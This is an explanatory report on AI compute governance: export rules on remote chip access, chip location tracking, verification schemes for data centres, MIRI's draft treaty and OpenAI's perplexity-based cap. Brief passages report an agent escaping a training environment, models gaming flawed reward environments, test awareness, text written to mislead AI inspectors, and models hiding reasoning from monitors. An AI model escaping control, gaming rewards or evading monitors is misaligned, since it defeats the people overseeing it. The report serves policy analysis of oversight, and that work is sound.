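A Chinese company that can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet does not have to smuggle them. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule restricting such rentals. The rule, described in Stan (2026), *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, requires suppliers to get a licence for any data centre in the world that provides more than a certain amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under American arms embargoes. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States and files monthly reports.

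The threshold for data centres is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power, or roughly 750 H100s at about 16,000 units each. Those chips would draw about 1 MW and take almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Satellites could not pick out a customer that small, but the data centre's operator knows who is paying for the computing.

The rule therefore depends on the sellers, who have to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including indirect owners, according to the text CyberScoop quotes. A data centre may lose a customer by investigating it closely, so it has a reason not to. The American government can put pressure on countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

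The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. It is too early to say how well the rule works, but SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the firm thinks Chinese developers may respond by training models at home and using foreign data centres only to run them. Washington would then know less about their training, because a developer that rents chips in Malaysia leaves records with a company that American officials can question, but those officials have no such access to a data centre in China.

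### Chips that report their location

A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make suppliers verify where exported AI chips are. They could do this through inspections, statements by companies or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The signalling method limits how far away a chip can be by timing its reply to a request from a trusted server. The chip signs the reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, and the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a Singapore server. An operator can delay a reply to make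 the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer unless someone has copied the key. A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't be located this way, but its failure to reply gives an inspector a reason to visit.

The chip industry has given different answers about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Sputnik reports that three companies developing location technology wrote to Congress in June that better checks would speed up export approvals and increase sales. All of these companies have money at stake, so an independent trial would be more informative than their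 statements.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 is looser than the public debate suggests. The Commerce Department could accept "periodic on-site audits" in place of electronic tracking and would have up to a year after enactment to require anything. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a company expecting an inspection can move chips before the inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors rely on short-notice visits for the same reason. The annual defence bill tabled in December takes language from the act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). Even if Congress keeps the tracking requirement, the committee's text applies to chips that companies export or transfer after it takes effect, so it would do little to find chips already smuggled to China.

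### Six ways to check what chips compute

Inspectors who know where 10,000 chips are would still need to find out whether the chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, looks at how rival states could do this. Inspectors would have to check that the operator described its computing truthfully, that the declared models have the properties the rules require, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody had a hidden data centre. The study covers only computing that uses thousands of chips for several months.

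It proposes six layers of checks, three technical and three that rely on people:

| Layer | What it could detect | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | Software, models or data that the operator did not declare | Some versions are common, but rival states would need better ones | Its users have to trust the chip's supplier |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips that does not fit the declared work | Some versions would fit existing chips, but the taps and the analysis need development | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
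| Sensors, such as power meters | Computing that the declared work does not account for | They would fit existing chips, but the analysis has unsolved problems | Inspectors probably need a separate, trusted cluster of computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an employee knows about | Ready to use | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Simple, with precedents | People may lie successfully |
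| National intelligence | Any violation, including a hidden site | Governments already do it | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Security features inside the chip could give inspectors the most detail, because the chip can record what it runs. But the supplier could also build in a way to spy on the user or switch the chip off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any use of a monitoring tool for enforcement. That might reassure China about an official off switch, but China could still suspect that the chip contained a secret one.

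Power meters avoid this problem because they only measure a data centre from outside. Inspectors estimate how much computing the site could have done with the power it used, then subtract the work that the operator declared. As with plutonium, a cheat could hide undeclared work within the measurement error. If the estimate is accurate to within 5% at a site with 100,000 chips, inspectors could miss the work of 5,000. Those chips could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months.

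Each layer could be enough by itself if states implemented it fully, according to the study, and together the layers would make up for one another's weaknesses. They can only do that if they fail for different reasons. Whistleblower programmes and interviews may well fail together, because a government that frightens its scientists weakens both, but a power meter would still work in such a country. However, cheats could probably get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, according to the study, so for now inspectors would have to rely mostly on people.

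### A design for rivals who don't trust each other's chips

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, develops the idea of network taps into a more complete system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published this draft in 2026. It assumes the hardest case, in which two hostile governments, each helped by its own companies, are trying to cheat and to steal secrets. The system would work like this:

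1. The operator divides its servers into units of, say, a few hundred chips. Each unit can communicate with the outside only through a monitored cable.
2. A network tap on the cable reads all the traffic. It turns each batch of data into a *hash*, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the data changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash alone.
3. The tap sends the hashes to both the inspector and the operator. The operator computes them again from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
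4. The operator keeps the data, or a way of reproducing it exactly, and lists what each batch contained, such as a chatbot's answer or a file transfer.
5. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the data behind them. It cannot invent a new record at this point, because the inspector already has the hash of the old one.
6. The data goes into a sealed facility inside the operator's data centre. At least three groups of computers re-run the work there: one that the operator trusts, one that the inspector trusts and one that a third party trusts.
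7. The computers check the results against the agreed rules. If they agree with one another, the facility releases a short verdict.

An operator that can't produce the right data fails the check. If the result of the re-run doesn't match the record, the operator may have lied or the equipment may be faulty. Someone then has to investigate, and the two governments would need to agree in advance on how to do it.

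With this design, neither China nor the United States would have to trust the other's processors, because each relies on its own computers and compares the results. Both have to inspect only simple parts, such as the splitters that copy a light signal from one glass fibre into two. Cankaya points out that nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with very simple devices. The data also stays inside the operator's building, which should make the system easier for companies to accept.

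It would still be intrusive, because somebody would have to watch the cables, keep track of everyone who enters and listen for radio signals that might carry data past the taps. Neither government has offered to let the other do this.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and to be ready in weeks or months. These are targets, not estimates from a working system. At $40,000 per chip, a site with 100,000 chips has $4 billion of hardware, so the targets would limit the cost of its monitoring equipment to $400 million, and ideally $40 million. The IAEA's yearly budget for safeguards worldwide is between those two amounts.

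### What researchers have built so far

The complete system is only a design, but some of its parts are already in use elsewhere. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp trading data. Unlike those devices, the system's taps would have to withstand a foreign intelligence service, so they would need another device that removes hidden messages from the traffic. Researchers at Rice University built one from a programmable network switch, but a treaty would probably need a version with fixed circuits, which nobody has made.

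It has also been hard to get exactly the same result when re-running a model. A chip rounds its result after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends partly on how many requests the chip is handling at once. Cankaya wrote software that recreates the order and used it to exactly reproduce the calculations of Qwen3 4B, a small Chinese model. This shows that rounding need not ruin the method. But the software was not designed for speed, and the largest models run across many chips.

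A mathematical technique called a *zero-knowledge proof* might eventually replace the sealed facility. It lets an operator prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data that went into it. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens (a token is a short piece of text). The chip that produced the proof could do the processing in roughly half a second. Proofs are therefore far too slow to cover everything a data centre computes, but they may be fast enough to check a small sample.

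Even an exact re-run doesn't show whether the work was allowed. To judge millions of records a day, the facility would need AI inspectors. Hausenloy and Li built a trial inspector from Anthropic's Claude. It used measurements such as power and temperature to distinguish training from ordinary use. An inspector that also reads the records could encounter text written to mislead it. If the inspector's AI is weaker than the AI it watches, its verdicts may be unreliable.

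The design also works better for monitoring the everyday use of models than their training. A unit of a few hundred chips can answer customers by itself, so relatively little data has to pass through the tap. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange enormous amounts of data, so inspectors might have to treat the whole cluster as one monitored unit or install much faster taps inside it. This is a serious limitation because many proposed rules, including caps on compute, concern training.

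### How many records an inspector has to check

An inspector who checks records at random needs relatively few to have a good chance of finding a false one. If 1% of the records are false and the inspector checks 300, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
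| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The number of checks an inspector needs hardly depends on the size of the data centre. If 1% of the records are false, 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, whether there are a million records or a billion. A secret training run that used 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips for months would probably make about 1% of the records false, so an inspector would be very likely to find it.

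A cheater also has to pass every check. Someone who falsifies 0.1% of the records has a 74% chance of passing one check of 300 records, but only a 5% chance of passing ten such checks. That risk might deter a government that would lose a great deal if it were caught, but might not deter one that expects nothing worse than a complaint from the Security Council.

Random checks are much worse at finding a single dangerous request. Cankaya gives the example of a company with 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. If it used 100 of the chips to produce zero-knowledge proofs, it could check about 11,000 requests daily, or one in 1.6 million. A day without failures would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. That would still allow for almost 5 million violations, any one of which could be a request for help with a biological weapon.

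The arithmetic also assumes that inspectors recognise every false record they check. If they notice only half of them, 300 checks detect a violation affecting 1% of records with a probability of 78% instead of 95%. False alarms are just as much of a problem. If one honest record in 10,000 fails because of a technical fault, a company that checks 11,000 a day will have about one false alarm a day. Inspectors would soon learn to blame the equipment, and a cheat could hope that they would do the same when a failure came from a false record. The two sides would have to measure the normal fault rate before they could rely on the system.

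### Proving which model was tested

Hashes could also show whether a company releases the same model that outsiders tested. When CAISI or the UK's AI Security Institute tests a model now, the public has to take the company's word that the two are the same. A tester could record a hash of the weights on the day of the test. Anyone with access to the weights could compute the hash again after release, and even the smallest change would produce a different hash.

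Customers of a closed model can't do this, because they never see the weights. The company could give an inspector a matching file while using a different model to answer customers. The random re-runs would catch this, because the sealed facility would run the weights with the recorded hash on a sample of real requests and check that the outputs match the answers customers received.

A model's behaviour depends on the instructions and software it runs with as well as on its weights, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face breach, so testing it with one set of instructions and software may provide little evidence of how it behaves with another. Cankaya therefore suggests that developers register hashes of the surrounding software and of every saved version of the model, and that only approved combinations be allowed to run, including inside the company.

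Companies change that software all the time, so someone would have to decide which changes need a new test. Testers would never catch up if every change needed one, but if too few did, the approved list would gradually go out of date. A matching hash also proves only that the model in use is the one that was tested, not that the test was good.

### Finding the chips that nobody declared

Random checks cover only the chips that inspectors already watch. If a government runs a secret data centre, that centre's records are not in the sample, so inspectors won't find it whether they check 3,000 declared records or 3 million. Iraq passed its nuclear inspections in the 1980s in much the same way, because inspectors checked only what it had declared.

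Inspectors could look for hidden sites by counting chips from the factory. They would take the number that manufacturers had made and subtract the chips they could locate and those that had broken or been scrapped. This could work fairly well for new chips if TSMC and its main customers cooperated, but less well for old ones. If SemiAnalysis is right, China already has up to a million restricted chips whose owners have good reason not to declare them. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for smuggled chips, so that a company could declare them without admitting to a crime. China is also building up its own chip industry, and only China could provide those production figures.

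Satellites and electricity records could narrow the search for the largest sites, but they would be less useful if a government spread the chips over many small ones. Baker and colleagues say inspectors would have to rule out large, scattered collections of chips, among other things. They treat satellite images and public information as supplements to the six layers because neither is reliable enough to be its own layer.

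The remaining way to find a secret site is through people who know about it. Suppose 200 people know about one, and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. But this assumes that they decide independently, and a government can choose loyal staff and threaten their families. The Soviet biological weapons programme had far more than 200 staff, and its scale still stayed secret until Pasechnik defected. The RAND study calls the effectiveness of whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence "unclear", which seems fair.

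The study doesn't cover smaller projects. Someone who has copied the weights of a finished model, or trained a cheaper one on its answers, doesn't need thousands of chips for months. A few servers in an office may be enough to run either model, and no one has proposed a way to inspect every office.

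## Two proposals to cap AI capability: a draft treaty and OpenAI's yardstick

A cap would stop developers from building models above a certain level of capability, even if no test had shown those models to be dangerous. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI, the nonprofit that published Cankaya's verification design, drafted a treaty that would ban large training runs worldwide, possibly for decades. A year later, OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on a series of limits and pass each one only when their safeguards are good enough. Neither proposal is in force.

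### What the draft treaty would forbid

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence human values, and that one without them could wipe out humanity. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, because governments refuse much smaller risks from nuclear plants. The 10% figure is an opinion, and experts disagree about it. In a 2023 survey that the draft cites, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower. But someone who thinks 2% is more realistic may still find that risk too high.

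The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. The draft starts with these two because neither could usefully stop alone. The authors estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody else did, a developer elsewhere would catch up in a couple of years. Other countries could gain security and access to AI infrastructure by joining, and might face sanctions if they refused.

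The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are strict by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would ban training it again.

Anyone with more than 16 chips of the H100's class in one place would also have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, so 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days:

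| Chips | Time to reach 10²² FLOP, where approval is needed | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban starts |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

An unmonitored group of 16 chips would therefore need about five years to break the ban, but less than three weeks to complete a run large enough to require approval. This gap seems tolerable, because a run of 10²² FLOP is tiny compared with the runs used to train frontier models. Linking 100 such groups over the internet would be more worrying. Their 1,600 chips could in theory reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days, though slow connections between the groups would make training much less efficient.

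A technical body would coordinate the inspections. Member states would first have to find existing chips, using sales records, electricity data, intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers develop reliable ways for chips to report their own use. The United States and China could also check each other independently. People could keep using existing models.

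The response to a violation would start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could escalate to disrupting the project. The draft is vague about the later steps, which are the ones a government deciding whether to cheat would most want to know about.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments will not adopt the treaty soon. They propose to begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and add the restrictions as political support grows. The US–China incident channel could be one such first step if the two governments set it up. But adding the restrictions gradually gives developers more time to build the models the treaty is meant to prevent.

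### Why the treaty would also ban research

A limit on training would gradually lose its effect if researchers kept learning to build better models with less compute, so the treaty would ban research that advances frontier AI or makes violations harder to detect. In the 2026 conference version of the draft, Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but necessary here. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by about a factor of seven. Methods unlike today's might need so little compute that limits on chips would not stop them.

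Governments would enforce the research ban through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs use only methods on an agreed list. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research, even if nobody knew who had done it or where. This check works only on training that the inspectors can see.

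The number of human researchers is also becoming a less useful guide. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, pointed out in December 2026 that AI systems are taking on more research into algorithms. A few people with many capable agents might do work that once needed a large laboratory, which would leave inspectors with fewer people to interview.

This is a problem for the whole draft, because the treaty would let people keep using existing models. Its authors wrote that if AI could already automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how models are used as well as how they are trained, which would require more invasive measures. In November 2026 METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The treaty may therefore already need the stricter rules they had hoped to avoid.

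### How compute thresholds age

The factor of three may be too low. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. According to the research group Epoch AI, they combined the trend in models' capabilities with data on training compute, then used a statistical analysis to separate the gains due to better software from those due to more compute.

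The table shows what would happen to a training run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today if each rate continued:

| Years from now | Compute needed if it falls threefold a year | Compute needed if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7.7 × 10²² FLOP |

At the sixfold rate, the work would require less than 10²⁴ FLOP after about 2.6 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 6), and a developer could then repeat it without breaking the treaty's ban. At the threefold rate, it would take about 4.2 years to reach that point.

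The limit of 16 chips would become outdated just as quickly. Work that takes those chips five years today would take ten months after one year of sixfold gains, and seven weeks after two. To preserve the original margin, the coalition would have to lower the limit to 2 chips after a year. After two years even a single chip would be too many, and inspectors would have to start checking ordinary computers. The draft treaty would stop the research partly to avoid these measures.

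Small hidden clusters may benefit less than these figures suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a design change makes a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times as efficient but a 10²⁰ FLOP run only 1.1 times as efficient. If much of the measured progress is like this, a threshold for small runs will last longer than the table implies.

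### What happens to laws that use 10²⁶

The laws have already begun to go out of date. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. The same day, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), shared the company's internal measurements in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, he also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any single training run. The developer would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, but a rule about single runs would not count it.

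California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model, so they can miss some of the models they are meant to cover. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, the duty to report did not apply to those models, whether or not the agents' behaviour met California's definition of deception.

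Anthropic supported the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53 as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has asked for 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. That makes the request more credible, although the company is also praising its own efficiency. At the sixfold annual rate, lowering the threshold tenfold would gain lawmakers only about 15 months.

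The EU's AI Act is in a better position because its threshold is already ten times lower and the European Commission can also designate models below it. American states could copy this power, but they would need officials who can judge what a model can do.

The disclosure also worried supporters of treaties that rely on compute. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called it "really bad news" because dangerous training might soon fit on chips that nobody monitors. Another member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" Claude models might not include the largest ones, Mythos and Fable. MIRI's limit is one-hundredth of the figure Anthropic disclosed, so it leaves more room for error, but only while the research ban holds.

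### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

In July 2026, 1,134 staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers asked for tools to *pace* AI development, which means slowing it when necessary so that safety work can keep up. Constantin (2026) mentions the request as one forerunner of OpenAI's proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, Altman went through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed with OpenAI's employees. The Information expected OpenAI to find it difficult to get all the developers to agree.

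Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for building smarter AI and for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on a first limit and would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing it. They could then raise the limit as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew.

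Unlike MIRI's treaty, this plan is meant to let development continue in steps, and it is much less complete. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to a company that did not. They suggest basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. Competing companies may disagree about that, and the proposal names nobody to settle the dispute.

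The two companies have already slowed down a little. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent had escaped from a training environment, according to Constantin. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to 机器之心. These decisions show that companies can pause voluntarily. But at METR's estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months, AI time horizons would grow by only about 30% in six weeks. A delay of this length therefore changes little unless other developers join in and the company uses the time well.

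### Perplexity, the proposed yardstick

To set a limit that several companies can share, they need a common measure of how capable a model is. OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. The model reads a text one token at a time and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came, and the text has *N* tokens, then:

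perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*)

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The values of −ln *p* are about 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average is about 1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every token a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2. AI companies usually publish the average itself (1.04 in the first case), which they call *log-perplexity* or *pre-training loss* and which is also lower for better models.

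In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's case for the measure. He argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a model to predict a very large amount of text. Understanding a proof, for example, helps a model predict its next line. Perplexity, a single number, can therefore reflect many abilities, including some that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers. And it still distinguishes between the best models when they have begun to get full marks on an exam.

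GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI had an unreleased model at 0.732 by November. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, but he doesn't know what they will be. People can therefore use the score to predict that new abilities are likely, but not to decide whether to prepare for better medicine or better cyberattacks.

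He also expects such models to be harder to audit and more aware of being tested. He wants developers to stop at an agreed score until they reach a specific monitoring milestone, such as a replacement for today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. This is one of the clearest conditions for lifting a cap in either proposal, though developers would still have to agree on how well the replacement must work.

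### Why Anthropic thinks perplexity is not enough

Kaplan considers perplexity an excellent research tool and responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own figures. But one of his three objections to using it for a limit is that it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table uses figures from Kaplan's post, as reported by 机器之心. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

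| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were released almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity could have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them.

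A perplexity cap might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models that started from equally good pre-training. Their capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would hold if a cap left post-training as the main way to compete, since companies would then put much more effort into it.

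Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily make a model score worse than its ability warrants. A developer could, for example, change how it ends pre-training and raise perplexity without harming the finished product. Customers do not pay for good perplexity, so the developer would lose almost nothing. To make a model fail capability tests, by contrast, a company would have to either spoil the product or lie about it. A limit based on perplexity would therefore need inspectors who can examine how the company trained the model as well as its score.

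Even scores that companies report honestly are hard to compare. Anthropic's first model, from 2023, had a published loss of 0.313, far below the 0.732 of OpenAI's best model in November 2026, but nobody thinks the older model is better. The companies measure different texts and divide them into tokens differently. If one model gives a word a probability of 0.25, its log-perplexity for that word is 1.39. If another splits the same word into two tokens and gives each 0.5, it has made an equally good prediction, but its average per token is 0.69. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that this difference would make Anthropic's models look better, and that OpenAI's defenders say it is easy to correct. They are probably right, since the companies could use the same text and divide the total loss by the text's length in characters. The text would have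 to stay secret, or a developer could train on it.

The third objection is that a cap on pre-training might make AI more dangerous. Companies would start with smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn to earn rewards in ways nobody intended. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan also published misalignment scores for four Claude models that went through post-training together. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, had the worst score, 3.19, and the largest, Fable 5.2, had the best, 2.67. Kaplan acknowledges that this is weak evidence. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, which may partly explain its better behaviour.

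OpenAI worries about the opposite danger. As pre-training improves, models can do more without writing down their reasoning, so people who read it see less of what the models are doing. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI models that monitor other models to improve too, though nobody has shown that they will improve fast enough.

Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and also track finished models' capabilities, how well they evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Outside evaluators with employee-like access would test models companies use internally. He also supports Amodei's idea of a waiting period before a company uses a new model for AI research. This combination would be harder to cheat than perplexity alone, but it would give companies more numbers to dispute. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also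 use any pause to find better training methods. Models might then improve suddenly once the companies resumed training.

### What a halt would cost

The harder a cap is to evade, the more it burdens people who have done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up useful AI, but reply that people could keep today's models and develop specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars. If the treaty had taken effect when MIRI published it, however, OpenAI almost certainly could not have trained the models behind its recent work in mathematics. Future models may help find cures for diseases, in which case a halt of several decades could lead to many deaths. MIRI's case for accepting that loss depends heavily on how likely extinction is without a halt.

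Some critics would rather protect society against dangerous AI than prevent it, for example by using AI to repair software before attackers find its flaws. According to the draft, such defences are worthwhile but will fail against some threats, including certain biological weapons. Other critics would wait until models are closer to being dangerous. The reply is that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so governments that wait might stop too late. This is a good argument for stopping early, but it doesn't show that 10²⁴ FLOP is the right limit.

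The treaty would also give governments more power over their citizens, including the power to inspect data centres, monitor training and track researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that governments already restrict nuclear research and conduct extensive surveillance, and they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and international oversight to prevent abuse. These safeguards would work best in countries with independent courts. A Chinese researcher wrongly accused of secret AI work might have no effective way to appeal.

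A related fear is that the United States and China would run the system for their own benefit. Smaller countries would have to give up building frontier AI until the two most powerful developers allowed it again. Pakistan's warning about pacing as "gatekeeping" applies directly to a two-member council. The draft's answer is that without a halt, one to ten people might control a superintelligence, which would be worse. That is persuasive if superintelligence is close and its builders can control it, but if it is decades away, the council's power would be the more immediate problem.

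The United States would also give up its lead in AI, which the authors list as a drawback. They think the lead is worth little if it means America is the first to build an uncontrollable superintelligence. An American official who expects to control it will value the lead much more, so the strength of this objection depends mostly on how difficult alignment is.

Some researchers hope to shorten any halt by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be both capable enough to solve alignment and safe enough to trust with the work. Since nobody knows how long a solution will take, they want an agreement that can last for decades but that leaders can end earlier.

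The draft treaty suggests several conditions for ending its cap. Alignment researchers should have a record of solving problems over several years and broadly agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Countries should have strong controls against misuse and a jointly monitored project to continue development. The draft leaves the details open, and it would be hard to test methods for superintelligence while the treaty forbids anyone to build one. OpenAI's suggested milestone is easier to reach, but better monitoring alone would not show that a more capable model was safe. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, governments that adopted a cap would eventually have to choose between keeping it indefinitely and lifting it without that evidence.

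## Secrecy in these cases: what inspectors must see and what can stay hidden

Anyone who checks compliance with a rule about frontier AI has to see things that developers and governments would rather hide. Existing arrangements mostly handle this by letting only a few people see them.

| Arrangement | What someone has to show | Who sees it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Whatever the company gives its auditor | The auditor and a board committee | The auditor's report, from everyone else |
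| CAISI's tests | A model, often without safeguards | American officials | Most results, and often the model's name |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Internal reports and, since October, much more | A few METR staff | Examples of weak monitoring; most of the best evidence on automated research |
| EU AI Act | A safety framework, test reports and, on demand, the model | The European Commission | Nearly all of it, from the public |
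| US–China incident channel | Not yet defined | The other government | Anything that neither side calls an incident |
| UN scientific panel | Nothing | Everyone can read its reports | Whatever companies have not published |
| Nuclear safeguards | Stocks, plant layouts, samples | IAEA inspectors | Bomb designs, and the military sites of the five recognised nuclear powers |
| Cankaya's design for checking chips | A random sample of what the chips did | Computers in a sealed facility | Weights, data and methods |
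| MIRI's draft treaty | Chips, and the methods behind approved training runs | The coalition's inspectors | Little about approved training |
| OpenAI's yardstick | A model's perplexity | Presumably other developers | How the developer got that score |

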